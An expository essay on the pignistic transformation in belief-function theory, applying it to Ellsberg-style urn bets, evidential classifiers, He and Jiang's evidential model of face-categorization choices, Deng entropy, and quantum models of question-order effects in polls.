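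There is also a good reason to follow BetP here. A bettor can pick one of the five other colours with a fair random device. Whatever the proportions in the urn, the chance that the ball has the chosen colour is (n − 1)/(5n). With 8 balls, this is 17.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for red. The bettor gets BetP's odds without assuming anything about the mixture. Random choice also protects against the possibility, which Jiroušek and Shenoy mention, that whoever filled the urn may have tried to make winning difficult. This method isn't available in Ellsberg's first choice, because the bettor can't bet on yellow.

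### When people prefer the unknown urn

People don't always avoid ambiguity. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* discusses another problem that goes back to Ellsberg, with two urns of 1,000 balls each. The balls in one urn are numbered from 1 to 1,000, with each number appearing once. The balls in the other urn have numbers in the same range, but any number may appear many times or not at all. A bettor chooses an urn and wins $100 if the ball drawn from it is number 687.

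Many people choose the unknown urn. The known urn offers only a one in a thousand chance, while the unknown urn might contain many balls with the right number. BetP over numbers again gives a tie, at 0.001 for both urns. So when two bets have the same BetP, people may prefer the known odds if it is 1/3 and the unknown odds if it is 1/1000. A rule that describes both preferences must use something besides BetP.

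### Should the ignorance affect the bet?

Smets's reply is that the theory is normative and concerns how people should bet, so evidence about how they do bet can't refute it. Ignorance also remains visible at the credal level. For Ellsberg's urn, the belief in red is 1/3 and the belief in black is 0, even though the two tickets have the same price. A bettor can see this and decide to inspect the urn before buying, which would be pointless if the proportions were known.

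The difference can also appear in later bets. Suppose the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow. By Dempster's rule, red and black then have even odds for both the even split and the unknown urn. For Ellsberg's urn, the 2/3 mass on "black or yellow" all moves to black, and red keeps 1/3. That is the lowest chance red could have, as with Mary in the murder of Mr. Jones, so this isn't a very attractive way for ignorance to influence bets.

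A better argument for the normative reply starts with a bettor who makes both of Ellsberg's choices, with a single draw settling both. The tickets on red and on "black or yellow" together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do the tickets on black and on "red or yellow". If the prize on each of the ambiguous tickets is raised to $101, someone who considers each choice separately and still prefers the known odds will receive $100 for certain, but could have had $101 for certain.

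A cautious bettor can avoid this loss by considering both choices together. The two ambiguous tickets make a package with no ambiguity, and even the most cautious person should prefer it. Caution can therefore lead to a loss when a person applies it to one ticket at a time, but the example doesn't show that the person was wrong to prefer red when that was the only choice on offer.

### Making room for caution

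The simplest alternative is lower expected utility, which values each focal set at its worst outcome. If a win is worth 1, Ellsberg's four tickets are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the order of the table, which matches the common preferences in both choices. But anyone who follows this rule will always choose red in the one-red-ball urn, even with a million balls, because the lower expected utility of every other colour is zero, and none of the people Jiroušek and Shenoy asked were that cautious.

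Leonid Hurwicz's criterion for complete ignorance takes a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. Denœux gives its extension to belief functions:

H(f) = α × lower EU(f) + (1 − α) × upper EU(f).

The pessimism index α lies between 0 and 1. Thomas Strat suggested reading it as the person's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. Of the investor's stocks, f2 has the highest lower and upper values, so it is best for every α. An investor with α above about 0.67 is cautious enough to prefer f1 to f4, while one with a lower α prefers f4.

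An index of 0.85 matches the typical answers to all three urn problems. In Ellsberg's urn, a ticket on black is worth 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.1, less than the 1/3 for a ticket on red. In the one-red-ball urn, a ticket on another colour is worth 0.15 × (n − 1)/n, which exceeds the 1/n for red when there are at least 8 balls. With 1,000 balls, a ticket on the unknown urn is worth 0.15, compared with 0.001 for the known urn.

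The last figure is hard to accept as a price. If utility is proportional to money, the bettor will pay up to $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if the number is 687. A ticket that pays $100 on every number except 687 is also worth $15, because the criterion does not depend on how many numbers a ticket covers. BetP over numbers prices the two tickets at $0.10 and $99.90.

Jiroušek and Shenoy keep BetP and reduce it where evidence is lacking. They replace each probability by the weight

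r(ω) = (1 − α) × BetP(ω) + α × Bel({ω}),

where a higher α now means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. Consider an urn with six possible colours and nothing known about the proportions. BetP values a $100 ticket on red at $16.67, and a person with α = 0.28 will pay at most $12. In the one-red-ball urn, the same person switches at 8 balls. Someone who holds on to red at 10 balls must have an α of at least 0.44.

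The weights run into trouble with Ellsberg's second choice. Adding the weights of the single colours gives 2(1 − α)/3 for "black or yellow" and (2 − α)/3 for "red or yellow", which is the wrong way round. If we calculate the weight of "black or yellow" as one event, its belief of 2/3 counts in full and it comes out ahead. Jiroušek and Shenoy prefer the second calculation because it fits Ellsberg's observations, but leave open how to choose between the two in general. One way to settle the matter is to apply the weighting to whole acts:

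V(f) = (1 − α) × pignistic EU(f) + α × lower EU(f).

For a ticket that either wins or loses, this is the same as calculating the weight of the whole winning event. It also covers acts with more than two outcomes, such as the investor's stocks. It can't explain why people choose the unknown urn with 1,000 balls, because it never gives an ambiguous ticket a value above its pignistic expected utility.

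Denœux describes a proposal by Ma and colleagues that lets the evidence determine the degree of caution. It uses Hurwicz's formula, with α equal to a measure of how unspecific the mass function over outcomes is. For a ticket that wins or loses, this measure is the mass on {win, lose}. The ticket on black then has α = 2/3 and a value of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, which is less than red's 1/3 and so matches the preference Ellsberg observed. But in the one-red-ball urn, α is (n − 1)/n and another colour is worth (n − 1)/n², which is always less than 1/n, so a person who followed this rule would always choose red. Denœux considers the proposal weakly justified, for other reasons.

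### Utilities that are intervals

All these criteria assume that a person can put an exact value on an ambiguous prospect. Denœux and Shenoy drop this assumption. In their example, a person compares the prospect "$100 or nothing, with no further information" with a lottery that pays $100 with a known probability p. The person might prefer the ambiguous prospect when p is at most 0.2, prefer the lottery when p is at least 0.3, and be unable to decide in between. The value of the prospect is then the interval from 0.2 to 0.3.

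In general, the person states a low value and a high value for each set A of possible outcomes. For a single outcome, the two coincide. The utility of an act is an interval with the ends

low U(f) = Σ m(A) × low(A)

high U(f) = Σ m(A) × high(A),

where m is the mass function over the act's outcomes. One act is at least as good as another if both ends of its interval are at least as high. If one interval lies strictly inside the other, the theory leaves the choice undecided.

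A person who values {win, lose} at between 0.2 and 0.3 values the ticket on black at between 0.13 and 0.2, and so prefers red. The same person prefers "black or yellow", worth 0.67, to "red or yellow", worth between 0.47 and 0.53. These preferences follow whenever the high value of {win, lose} is below 1/2. With 1,000 balls, the person chooses the unknown urn as long as the low value is at least 0.001.

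In the one-red-ball urn, the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 would favour another colour from 6 balls on, which is too early to match the informal survey. An interval from 0.1 to 0.16 fits better. It favours red up to 7 balls and another colour from 11 on, and leaves the choice open from 8 to 10, roughly where people disagreed. But this isn't strong evidence for the theory because, as Denœux and Shenoy point out, the respondents had to name a colour even if they were undecided.

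The table compares the rules with the common answers:

| Rule | Red or black | Red or yellow, or black or yellow | Gives up the one red ball from | 1,000 balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetP over states | Tie | Tie | 7 balls | Tie |
| Lower expected utility | Red | Black or yellow | Never | Known urn |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.85 | Red | Black or yellow | 8 balls | Unknown urn |
| BetP reduced towards belief, α = 0.28 | Red | Black or yellow | 8 balls | Known urn |
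| Interval from 0.1 to 0.16 | Red | Black or yellow | 11 balls, undecided from 8 | Unknown urn |
| Common answers | Red | Black or yellow | 8 or 9 balls | Often the unknown urn |

The values of α and the interval were chosen to fit the one-red-ball urn, so their success there doesn't test them. For a real test, a reviewer of Jiroušek and Shenoy's article suggested estimating α for each person in one problem and using it to predict that person's choices in the others.

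### What the alternatives cost

With more flexible rules, the person must supply more information. For four possible prizes, BetP requires only two utilities, while the full interval theory requires 24 numbers. The other 22 are two values for each of the 11 sets with more than one prize. Jaffray's dominance axiom, which makes the value of a set depend only on its worst and best members, reduces the total to 14. If the person also uses the same pair of pessimism indices for every set, four numbers are enough.

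| Rule | Numbers needed for 4 outcomes | For 10 outcomes | Can leave acts unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP or lower expected utility | 2 | 8 | No |
| Hurwicz | 3 | 9 | No |
| Intervals, same two indices for every set | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Intervals with dominance | 14 | 98 | Yes |
| Intervals in full | 24 | 2,034 | Yes |

The count of numbers needed for BetP does not include the choice of which states to list. The simplest interval model needs only two more numbers than BetP, and its main drawback is that it may not settle which option to choose.

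Suppose the investor uses pessimism indices of 0.8 for the low end and 0.6 for the high end. The intervals are then 30.3 to 31.6 for stock f1, 35.1 to 40.0 for f2, 12.2 to 21.6 for f3 and 27.7 to 33.1 for f4. The investor should buy f2. If f2 sells out, the investor can't use the theory to rank f1 against f4, because the interval for f1 lies inside the one for f4.

An investor who doesn't want to state any indices can use the whole range from lower to upper expected utility as the interval. Denœux shows that one act then ranks above another exactly when it does so under the Hurwicz criterion for every α. Stock f2 still comes first, but no two of the other stocks can be ranked. Nor can the options in either of Ellsberg's choices or in the 1,000-ball problem. A stricter rule ranks one act above another only if its lower expected utility is at least as high as the other's upper expected utility.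 Under this rule, none of the four stocks ranks above any other.

### Classifiers that report their ignorance

Some recent machine-learning systems choose an answer using BetP and report ignorance as a separate number. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops a neural network that classifies images by predicting a belief function over sets of classes. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them, such as 20. It converts the belief function into pignistic probabilities and returns the most probable class. It also reports the width of the credal set, which is the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities that the belief function allows for that class.

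The three-colour urns show why a separate measure is useful. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p(ω) log2 p(ω), which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. The entropy of BetP can't distinguish the urns. Another measure that Manchingal uses, non-specificity, is calculated from the masses as Σ m(A) log2 |A|, and is zero if all the mass is on single elements.

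| Urn | Entropy of BetP | Credal width for black | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known even split | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Ellsberg's urn | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unknown urn | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |

Manchingal's experiments show a similar difference on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes. Across six types of classifier, entropy was closely linked to the probability of the predicted class, while non-specificity had almost no correlation with it, so non-specificity provides information that the probability alone does not. The belief-function network's predictions on CIFAR-10 images mostly had high confidence and narrow credal sets. On images of house numbers or landscapes, which belong to none of its classes, the widths of the credal sets varied much more and depended less on the confidence.

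Manchingal reports that the network was more robust than traditional networks and better at detecting images unlike those it had trained on. BetP alone can indicate that a prediction is doubtful, but not whether the doubt comes from ignorance. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, the entropy of the pignistic probabilities stayed low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and was high beyond that.

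Manchingal also applies the method to the language model Llama 2. At each step, the modified model predicts a belief function over possible next tokens (words or parts of words), converts it into a probability distribution, and uses that distribution to choose a token.

The distinction between ignorance and ambiguity helps in deciding whether to collect more examples when an answer is doubtful. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" a pignistic probability of 1/2 each. If the masses are 0.5 on {cat} and 0.5 on {dog}, the classifier has learned that images like this one are cats half the time, and more examples of the same kind won't help. If the whole mass is on {cat, dog}, it hasn't learned how often such images are cats, and more examples might help.

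## Extra uncertainty in choice: the face categorization experiments

A belief function can also describe a person who hasn't decided what to do. Zichang He and Wen Jiang use one to predict how people choose between two actions, and BetP is the obvious way to divide the undecided cases between them. They apply it to the disjunction effect, in which people choose an action more or less often when a prior question is left open than they do on average across its possible answers.

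Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, review the best-known cases. In one, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people whether they would play a gamble a second time. 69 per cent chose to play again when they knew they had won the first round, 59 per cent when they knew they had lost, and only 36 per cent when they didn't know the result. Whatever probability people gave to having won, a weighted average of 69 and 59 can't be as low as 36.

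Shafir and Tversky found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. People defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the opponent would defect, 84 per cent when they knew the opponent would cooperate, and 63 per cent when they didn't know. Later experiments reproduced the result for this game, though some found a weaker effect. A series of studies published in 2001 failed to reproduce the result for the gamble.

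### Labelling a face before acting

*Exploring the relations between categorization and decision making with regard to realistic face stimuli* (Townsend et al., 2000) introduced a task in which people answer the prior question themselves. Participants see a face, label it a "good guy" or a "bad guy", and then choose to attack or withdraw. On other trials they choose an action without labeling the face. Townsend and colleagues tested 138 people and checked whether each person's attack rate differed between the two kinds of trial. The difference was statistically significant for 38 people when the faces were narrow and for 34 when they were wide. Chance alone would produce about seven for each face type.

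Townsend and colleagues published only the results of these tests, not the attack rates, so Busemeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 26 students. (In their paper, He and Jiang credit the resulting figures to Townsend and colleagues, but they come from Busemeyer and colleagues' 2009 study.) There were 34 photographs, half of narrow faces with thick lips and half of wide faces with thin lips. A narrow face had a 60 per cent chance of being bad, and a wide face had a 60 per cent chance of being good. Attacking was the right action for 70 per cent of bad guys and 30 per cent of good guys. The students had a verbal description of these tendencies but not the percentages. After each choice, the screen showed whether the student had received an imaginary $20 or been mugged.

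For each type of face, every student contributed 51 trials with a label and 17 without, which makes 1,326 and 442 observations in all.

| Face | Labelled good | Attack rate after "good" | Attack rate after "bad" | Overall attack rate with labels | Attack rate without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wide | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

By the law of total probability, the overall attack rate for narrow faces with labels is 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63 = 0.59. Without labels, the rate was 0.69, ten percentage points higher, and 20 of the 26 students showed a difference in this direction. No weighted average of the two rates after a label can produce 0.69, because it is higher than both. For wide faces, the difference was small and not significant.

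The students' labels gave them no information about which action would be rewarded. For a narrow face, attacking is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, whatever the student calls it. To get the most rewards, a student should therefore attack every narrow face and withdraw from every wide one, with or without a label. BetP, used as advice, leads to the same policy, because the chances are known and there is no undivided mass. The experiment tests descriptions of how people choose and has little bearing on Smets's claims about how they should bet.

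### Smaller gaps in larger samples

Wang and Busemeyer reported three more experiments with 721 people in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (2016). They reversed the meaning of the face shapes for some participants, so the results below are for whichever shape, narrow or wide, was usually bad.

| Experiment | People | Attack rate after "bad" | Attack rate without labels | Gap |
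|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 286 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 3, right action rewarded 60% of the time | 129 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3, right action rewarded 80% of the time | 137 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Across the first two experiments, the average gap was 0.035, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.053. For faces that were usually good, it was 0.008, with an interval that includes zero. Wang and Busemeyer also report a replication by Robert Nosofsky with 18 people, who showed a gap of 0.11 for usually bad faces and none for usually good ones.

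The effect therefore seems real but is much smaller than the 2009 study suggested, and its most surprising feature has largely gone. In 2009, the attack rate without labels was clearly higher than the rate after "bad", but in the later experiments it was about the same or lower. A change in how people privately judged the faces could therefore explain the gap. In Experiment 2, for example, people attacked 37 per cent of the time after "good", so they would attack 60 per cent of the time without labels if they privately judged about 96 per cent of the faces to be bad, instead of the 76 per cent they labelled that way. In Experiment 1, people gave almost the same labels whether or not they also had to act. This counts against the explanation but can't exclude it, because nobody can observe a private judgement on a trial without labels.

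Another condition shows how different weights can create a gap without breaking any law of probability. On some trials in Experiment 2, the computer showed people the face's group. They attacked 69 per cent of the time when the label was "bad" and 40 per cent when it was "good". The label was "bad" for 60 per cent of these faces, so the overall attack rate was about 57 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without labels. An ordinary probability model predicts this kind of gap, because people themselves call more than 60 per cent of such faces bad.

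### An undecided state

The standard description of this task is a Markov model, in which a person moves between mental states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Wang and Busemeyer prove that no such model can produce a gap between labelled and unlabelled trials if its parameters are the same for both. He and Jiang (2017), in *An evidential Markov decision making model*, try to improve the model by adding an undecided state between attacking and withdrawing. Everyone starts out undecided, then moves between the three states for two seconds, roughly the time a decision takes, at rates that depend on the payoffs for right and wrong choices. The state probabilities then become the masses of a belief function, with the undecided state as the set {attack, withdraw}.

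For the narrow faces of the 2009 study, He and Jiang obtain these masses:

| | Attack | Undecided | Withdraw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled good | 0.0264 | 0.0811 | 0.0625 | 0.17 |
| Labelled bad | 0.3050 | 0.3960 | 0.1290 | 0.83 |
| No label | 0.3314 | 0.4771 | 0.1915 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. He and Jiang suppose that people hesitate more when they haven't labelled the face, but in their model the undecided mass is 0.4771 either way. That figure comes from the model's payoffs, since the experiment didn't measure hesitation.

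BetP gives half of the undecided mass to attacking. With labels, the probability of an attack is

0.0264 + 0.0811/2 + 0.3050 + 0.3960/2 = 0.57,

and without labels it is 0.3314 + 0.4771/2 = 0.57. The predicted gap is zero, while the observed gap was 0.10.

Changing the payoffs or the amount of hesitation wouldn't help. The belief function without a label is a mixture of the belief functions for the two labels. If p is the probability of the label "good", linearity implies that

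BetP(attack) = p × BetP(attack, given "good") + (1 − p) × BetP(attack, given "bad").

This is the law of total probability, which the data violate. The unequal rules have the same problem, because if a fixed share of the undecided mass goes to attacking, whether a tenth or nine tenths, the probability of attacking is still the same in both conditions. Even the plausibility transformation, which isn't linear in general, gives 0.547 in both conditions. It divides by the sum of the plausibilities, which is the same for both labels because the undecided share is the same.

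The masses themselves are compatible with the data. Without labels, an attack has a belief of 0.33 and a plausibility of 0.81, and the observed rate of 0.69 lies between them. To match the observed rates, about 54 per cent of the undecided mass must be assigned to attacking when there are labels, and about 75 per cent when there are none. Anyone using the model therefore has to explain why labelling a face would change how undecided people finally act.

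### Deng entropy and the extra uncertainty degree

He and Jiang look for this reason in the amount of uncertainty, which they measure with a formula that Yong Deng proposed. Deng, in *Deng entropy*, generalizes the ordinary Shannon entropy of a probability distribution to mass functions:

E(m) = −Σ m(A) log2 [m(A) / (2^|A| − 1)], over all focal sets A.

2^|A| − 1 is the number of non-empty subsets of A, so mass on a large set adds more uncertainty than mass on a small one. If all the mass is on single elements, the formula gives the Shannon entropy.

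To apply it, He and Jiang list four possibilities, which combine a good or bad face with an attack or a withdrawal. With a label, a definite action corresponds to one of the four and indecision to a set of two. Without a label, a definite action corresponds to a set of two, since the face could be good or bad, and indecision to all four. The undecided mass without a label contributes −0.4771 × log2(0.4771/15) = 2.37 to the entropy. The total entropy is 2.8715 with labels and 4.1868 without.

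From these totals, He and Jiang calculate an "extra uncertainty degree":

γ = |4.1868 − 2.8715| / (4.1868 + 2.8715) = 0.186.

They then add γ to the half of the undecided mass that BetP gives to attacking, but only on trials without labels:

P(attack) = 0.3314 + (0.5 + 0.186) × 0.4771 = 0.659.

With labels, they keep the equal division and its probability of 0.57. The predicted gap is therefore γ × 0.4771 = 0.089, close to the observed 0.10.

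The entropy calculation does not determine whether the extra share should go to attacking. He and Jiang justify the direction by arguing that people like their beliefs and actions to agree, and that hesitant people therefore tend to attack. But the formula would work equally well with γ subtracted, which would predict an attack rate of 0.48. In the prisoner's dilemma, not knowing the opponent's move makes people less likely to defect, so there the extra share would have to go to cooperation. The direction has to come from the results or from a separate psychological theory.

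Busemeyer and colleagues had warned that adding a hidden state that people enter only on trials without labels lets a Markov model fit any pattern in this experiment. The undecided state in He and Jiang's model exists on both kinds of trial, but they divide its mass by a special rule on trials without labels, which has much the same effect. Their model has the advantage that a formula determines the size of the shift, so its prediction can be wrong.

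### How well the predictions hold up

He and Jiang compare their model with five sets of results for narrow faces:

| Data | Observed gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 study, label before action | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| 2009 study, action before label | 0.09 | 0.082 |
| 2016, Experiment 1 | 0.05 | 0.076 |
| 2016, Experiment 2 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| 2016, Experiment 3, 60% reward | 0.04 | 0.060 |

The model gets the order of the observations roughly right, but its predictions are too low for the 2009 data and too high for all the later experiments. For Experiments 1 and 2, they are above Wang and Busemeyer's confidence interval. He and Jiang report an average error of only about 0.5 percentage points, but this is the difference between the average prediction and the average observation, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The typical error for a single row is about 1.7 points, which is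 large given that most of the observed gaps are only 4 or 5 points.

The first two of the five rows are also not independent tests, because they come from the same 26 people and use the same trials without labels. He and Jiang calculate the later gaps from rounded averages, which makes them slightly larger than the 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03 that Wang and Busemeyer report. They also omit the condition with an 80 per cent reward rate, in which there was no gap.

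The model always predicts a nonzero gap if anyone is undecided. Without a label, each focal set has twice as many elements, which adds at least log2 3, or about 1.58, to the entropy. Merging the two labels removes at most 1. The entropy is therefore at least 0.58 higher without labels, so γ is always positive and some of the undecided mass always shifts.

This is a serious problem for wide faces. The payoffs for right and wrong choices were the same as for narrow faces, so the model's transition rates should be the same too. With 84 per cent of the faces labelled good, BetP gives an attack rate of 0.43, and the predicted shift is again about 0.09. The rate without labels should be about 0.52 if the shift is towards attacking, or 0.34 if it is towards withdrawing. The observed rate was 0.39, which is 0.02 above the rate with labels, and the gap averaged zero across the five sets of results.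 He and Jiang report predictions for narrow faces only.

### The choice of entropy

He and Jiang tried several other measures of uncertainty in their formula and preferred Deng entropy because its predictions had the smallest error. Since they made this comparison on the data they wanted to explain, the good fit is weak evidence that Deng entropy measures hesitation. There are many measures to choose from: *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory* (2025) reviews 65, of which 43 appeared in the last decade. The prediction changes considerably with the measure, and also with the list of possibilities:

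| Measure | With labels | Without labels | γ | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng entropy, as He and Jiang apply it | 2.87 | 4.19 | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| Deng entropy, only two possibilities without labels | 2.87 | 2.25 | 0.121 | 0.058 |
| Highest entropy in the credal set | 1.66 | 2.00 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Non-specificity | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.512 | 0.244 |

The second row lists only "attack" and "withdraw" for trials without labels, as He and Jiang first define the frame. Uncertainty is then lower without labels, but the formula still gives a positive γ because it ignores the sign of the difference. With non-specificity, attacking receives 0.5 + 0.512 of the undecided mass, which is more than all of it. He and Jiang say γ will stay below 0.5 because the observed effect is less than 0.1, but this uses the result to justify the prediction.

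The third row uses the greatest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the credal set. In *Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory*, Moral-García and Abellán (2020) describe this as the only measure for belief functions with all the necessary mathematical properties, though it is hard to compute. With this measure, He and Jiang's formula would fit the later experiments better and the 2009 study worse.

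Abellán (2017) showed in *Analyzing properties of Deng entropy in the theory of evidence* that Deng entropy lacks most of those properties. One difficulty is that it can be higher for a person with some evidence for each possibility than for a person with no evidence at all. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b. With no evidence, all the mass is on {a, b} and the Deng entropy is log2 3, or about 1.58. If the masses are instead 1/3 on each of {a}, {b} and {a, b}, it is about 2.11.

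He and Jiang give another example in *A quantum dynamic belief decision making model* (2017). Someone wants to find out which of 32 students came first in an exam, and the teacher will answer only yes or no. If there is a single winner, five questions are enough, since each answer can halve the list. If any number of students may have tied for first place, and every combination has the same mass, the Deng entropy is about 48. He and Jiang conclude that 48 questions are necessary and reject an earlier answer of 32. But 32 questions are enough, because the person can ask about each student in turn.

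### Quantum models of the same choices

The main competitors of the evidential model borrow their mathematics, though not their physics, from quantum theory. They assign each path to a decision an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude is a probability. When a person labels the face, the probabilities of the two paths to an attack add up in the ordinary way. When there is no label, the amplitudes add up first and the model squares the total. If x is the probability of labelling the face good and attacking, and y that of labelling it bad and attacking, the probability of an attack without labels is

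P(attack) = x + y + 2√(xy) cos θ.

The last term, called interference, can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the angle θ between the amplitudes. For narrow faces, Busemeyer and colleagues use x = 0.19 × 0.40 = 0.076 and y = 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.486, which add up to 0.56. Setting cos θ to 0.333 adds 0.13 and gives the observed 0.69. They chose the angle to match that number rather than deriving it independently.

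This simple version also requires the attack rates after "good" and "bad" to add up to one. They nearly do for narrow faces, but total only about 0.89 for wide faces. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore use a model with four states, one for each combination of label and action. An "entanglement" parameter makes beliefs and actions adjust to each other, so a person inclined to attack also comes to see the face as bad. If the parameter is zero, there is no interference. In the 2009 study, they set it to zero for wide faces and 0.96 for narrow ones. The model then predicted an attack rate of 0.74 for narrow faces without labels. Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that using three parameters to fit four data points is "not very impressive at this point".

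Wang and Busemeyer made a stronger test. They used one entanglement value for both types of face and fitted five parameters to 12 results from Experiment 2. With the parameters fixed, they then predicted 24 results from Experiment 3, and did the same with an ordinary Markov model:

| Model | Typical error when fitted to Experiment 2 | Typical error in predicting Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.024 | 0.068 |
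| Quantum | 0.061 | 0.058 |

The quantum model predicted the new results slightly better, although it had fitted the old ones much worse. For usually bad faces, it predicted a gap of 0.02 at both reward rates; the observed gaps were 0.03 and zero. It also predicted no gap for usually good faces, but only because Wang and Busemeyer, like He and Jiang, had built part of the pattern into their model. They had made the utilities of attacking good and bad guys equal and opposite for those faces, which cancels the interference.

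He and Jiang regard the entanglement parameter as the main weakness of the quantum model, because researchers have to set it by hand, while γ follows from the masses. But γ also depends on the researcher's choice of entropy measure, list of possibilities and direction of shift. Researchers have also used the quantum model to predict results in new conditions with its parameters already fixed, which is a harder test than comparing the evidential model with known gaps.

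He and Jiang have also combined the two approaches. *A quantum dynamic belief decision making model* adds an undecided state to a quantum model and uses Deng entropy to calculate the degree of entanglement. In *A quantum dynamic belief model to explain the interference effects of categorization* (2017), they again divide the undecided cases differently with and without labels. *An evidential dynamical model to predict the interference effect of categorization* (2018) presents another version, described as simpler than the evidential Markov model and as having no artificially defined parameter.

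In both of the 2017 quantum versions, the equations for good and bad faces are separate, so a person's belief about the face can't change while they decide. Busemeyer and colleagues had shown that interference disappears in this case. The quantum part of the calculation then obeys the law of total probability, just as BetP does, so any departure from that law has to come from the rule for dividing the undecided cases.

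## Order effects in judgement and choice

Researchers also apply quantum models to a simpler finding, that people's answers to two questions can depend on which question comes first. In the literature on belief functions, "order" has two other meanings, unrelated to the sequence in which a person meets questions or evidence. One is the order of calculation steps, such as conditioning before or after the transformation, which gave the judge two different odds on Mary. The other is a ranking of the possibilities inside a focal set.

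### Why BetP ignores the sequence

A survey might ask whether Bill Clinton is honest and whether Al Gore is honest. The frame has four possibilities: both are honest, only Clinton is, only Gore is, or neither is. The event "Clinton is honest and Gore is honest" is the same subset of this frame whichever name comes first, so it has only one pignistic probability. Dempster's rule also gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, because B ∩ C = C ∩ B and the product of two masses doesn't depend on their order.

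Ordinary probability has the same property. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* gives a one-line proof for the case where each person has a fixed answer to each question. The people who would say yes to one question and no to the other are the same whichever question is asked first.

Dempster's rule does allow one kind of order effect. The question about Gore may remind people of something that also bears on Clinton. Only those asked about Clinton second have that reminder when they answer the Clinton question. Once everybody has heard both questions, they have the same evidence, so the rule gives them the same belief. If the pollster then repeated the Clinton question to those who had heard it first, their answers should match those of the people who heard it second.

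### Four Gallup polls

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Clinton and Gore were honest, half of them in each order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the results. When the Clinton question came first, 50 per cent called Clinton honest and 60 per cent called Gore honest. When the Gore question came first, 68 per cent called Gore honest and 57 per cent called Clinton honest. Gore therefore led by 18 points when each man was asked about first, but by only 3 points when each was asked about second.

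*Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) lists this poll with three others from a 2002 review by David Moore. The figures are percentages.

| Subject of the two questions | People | Rates in first position | Rates in second position | Effect of coming second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of Clinton and Gore | 1,002 | 50 and 68 | 57 and 60 | The rates move together |
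| Honesty of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole | 1,015 | 41 and 60 | 33 and 64 | The rates move apart |
| Whether many white people dislike black people, and the reverse | 1,004 | 41 and 46 | 53 and 56 | Both rise |
| Whether Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 1,061 | 64 and 45 | 52 and 33 | Both fall |

Survey researchers usually look for a separate cause behind each pattern. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) used surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries to examine two such causes: a norm of treating both sides evenly and a contrast between the two subjects. The quantum account instead offers one mechanism for all four patterns.

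### Questions as operations

In the simplest quantum model, a person's opinion is an arrow of length one. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Answering changes the opinion by moving the arrow onto the axis of the answer given. The next question starts from this new position, so the result depends on whether the person is asked about Clinton or Gore first, which means that the two questions do not commute.

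Suppose the "yes" axes for Clinton and Gore are 30 degrees apart, and a person's arrow is 60 degrees from Clinton's and 30 degrees from Gore's. The probability of "yes" to the first question is cos² 60° = 0.25 if it is about Clinton and cos² 30° = 0.75 if it is about Gore. Whichever answer the person gives, the probability of giving the same answer to the second question is cos² 30° = 0.75.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
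|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| No to both | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |

Clinton's rate rises from 0.25 when he is asked about first to 0.625 when he is asked about second, and Gore's falls from 0.75 to 0.375. But the probability that the two answers differ is 0.25 in both orders.

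Wang and Busemeyer (2013) showed that this always happens in models of this type, and called the result the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. If A and B are the two questions and the first letter in each bracket is the first answer,

P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) = P(B yes, A no) + P(B no, A yes).

The left side refers to people who hear A first, and the right side to people who hear B first. A short calculation shows why the equality holds. Let P be the projection onto "yes" for Clinton and Q the projection onto "yes" for Gore. The probability that the two answers agree when Clinton comes first is the expected value, in the person's state, of

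PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

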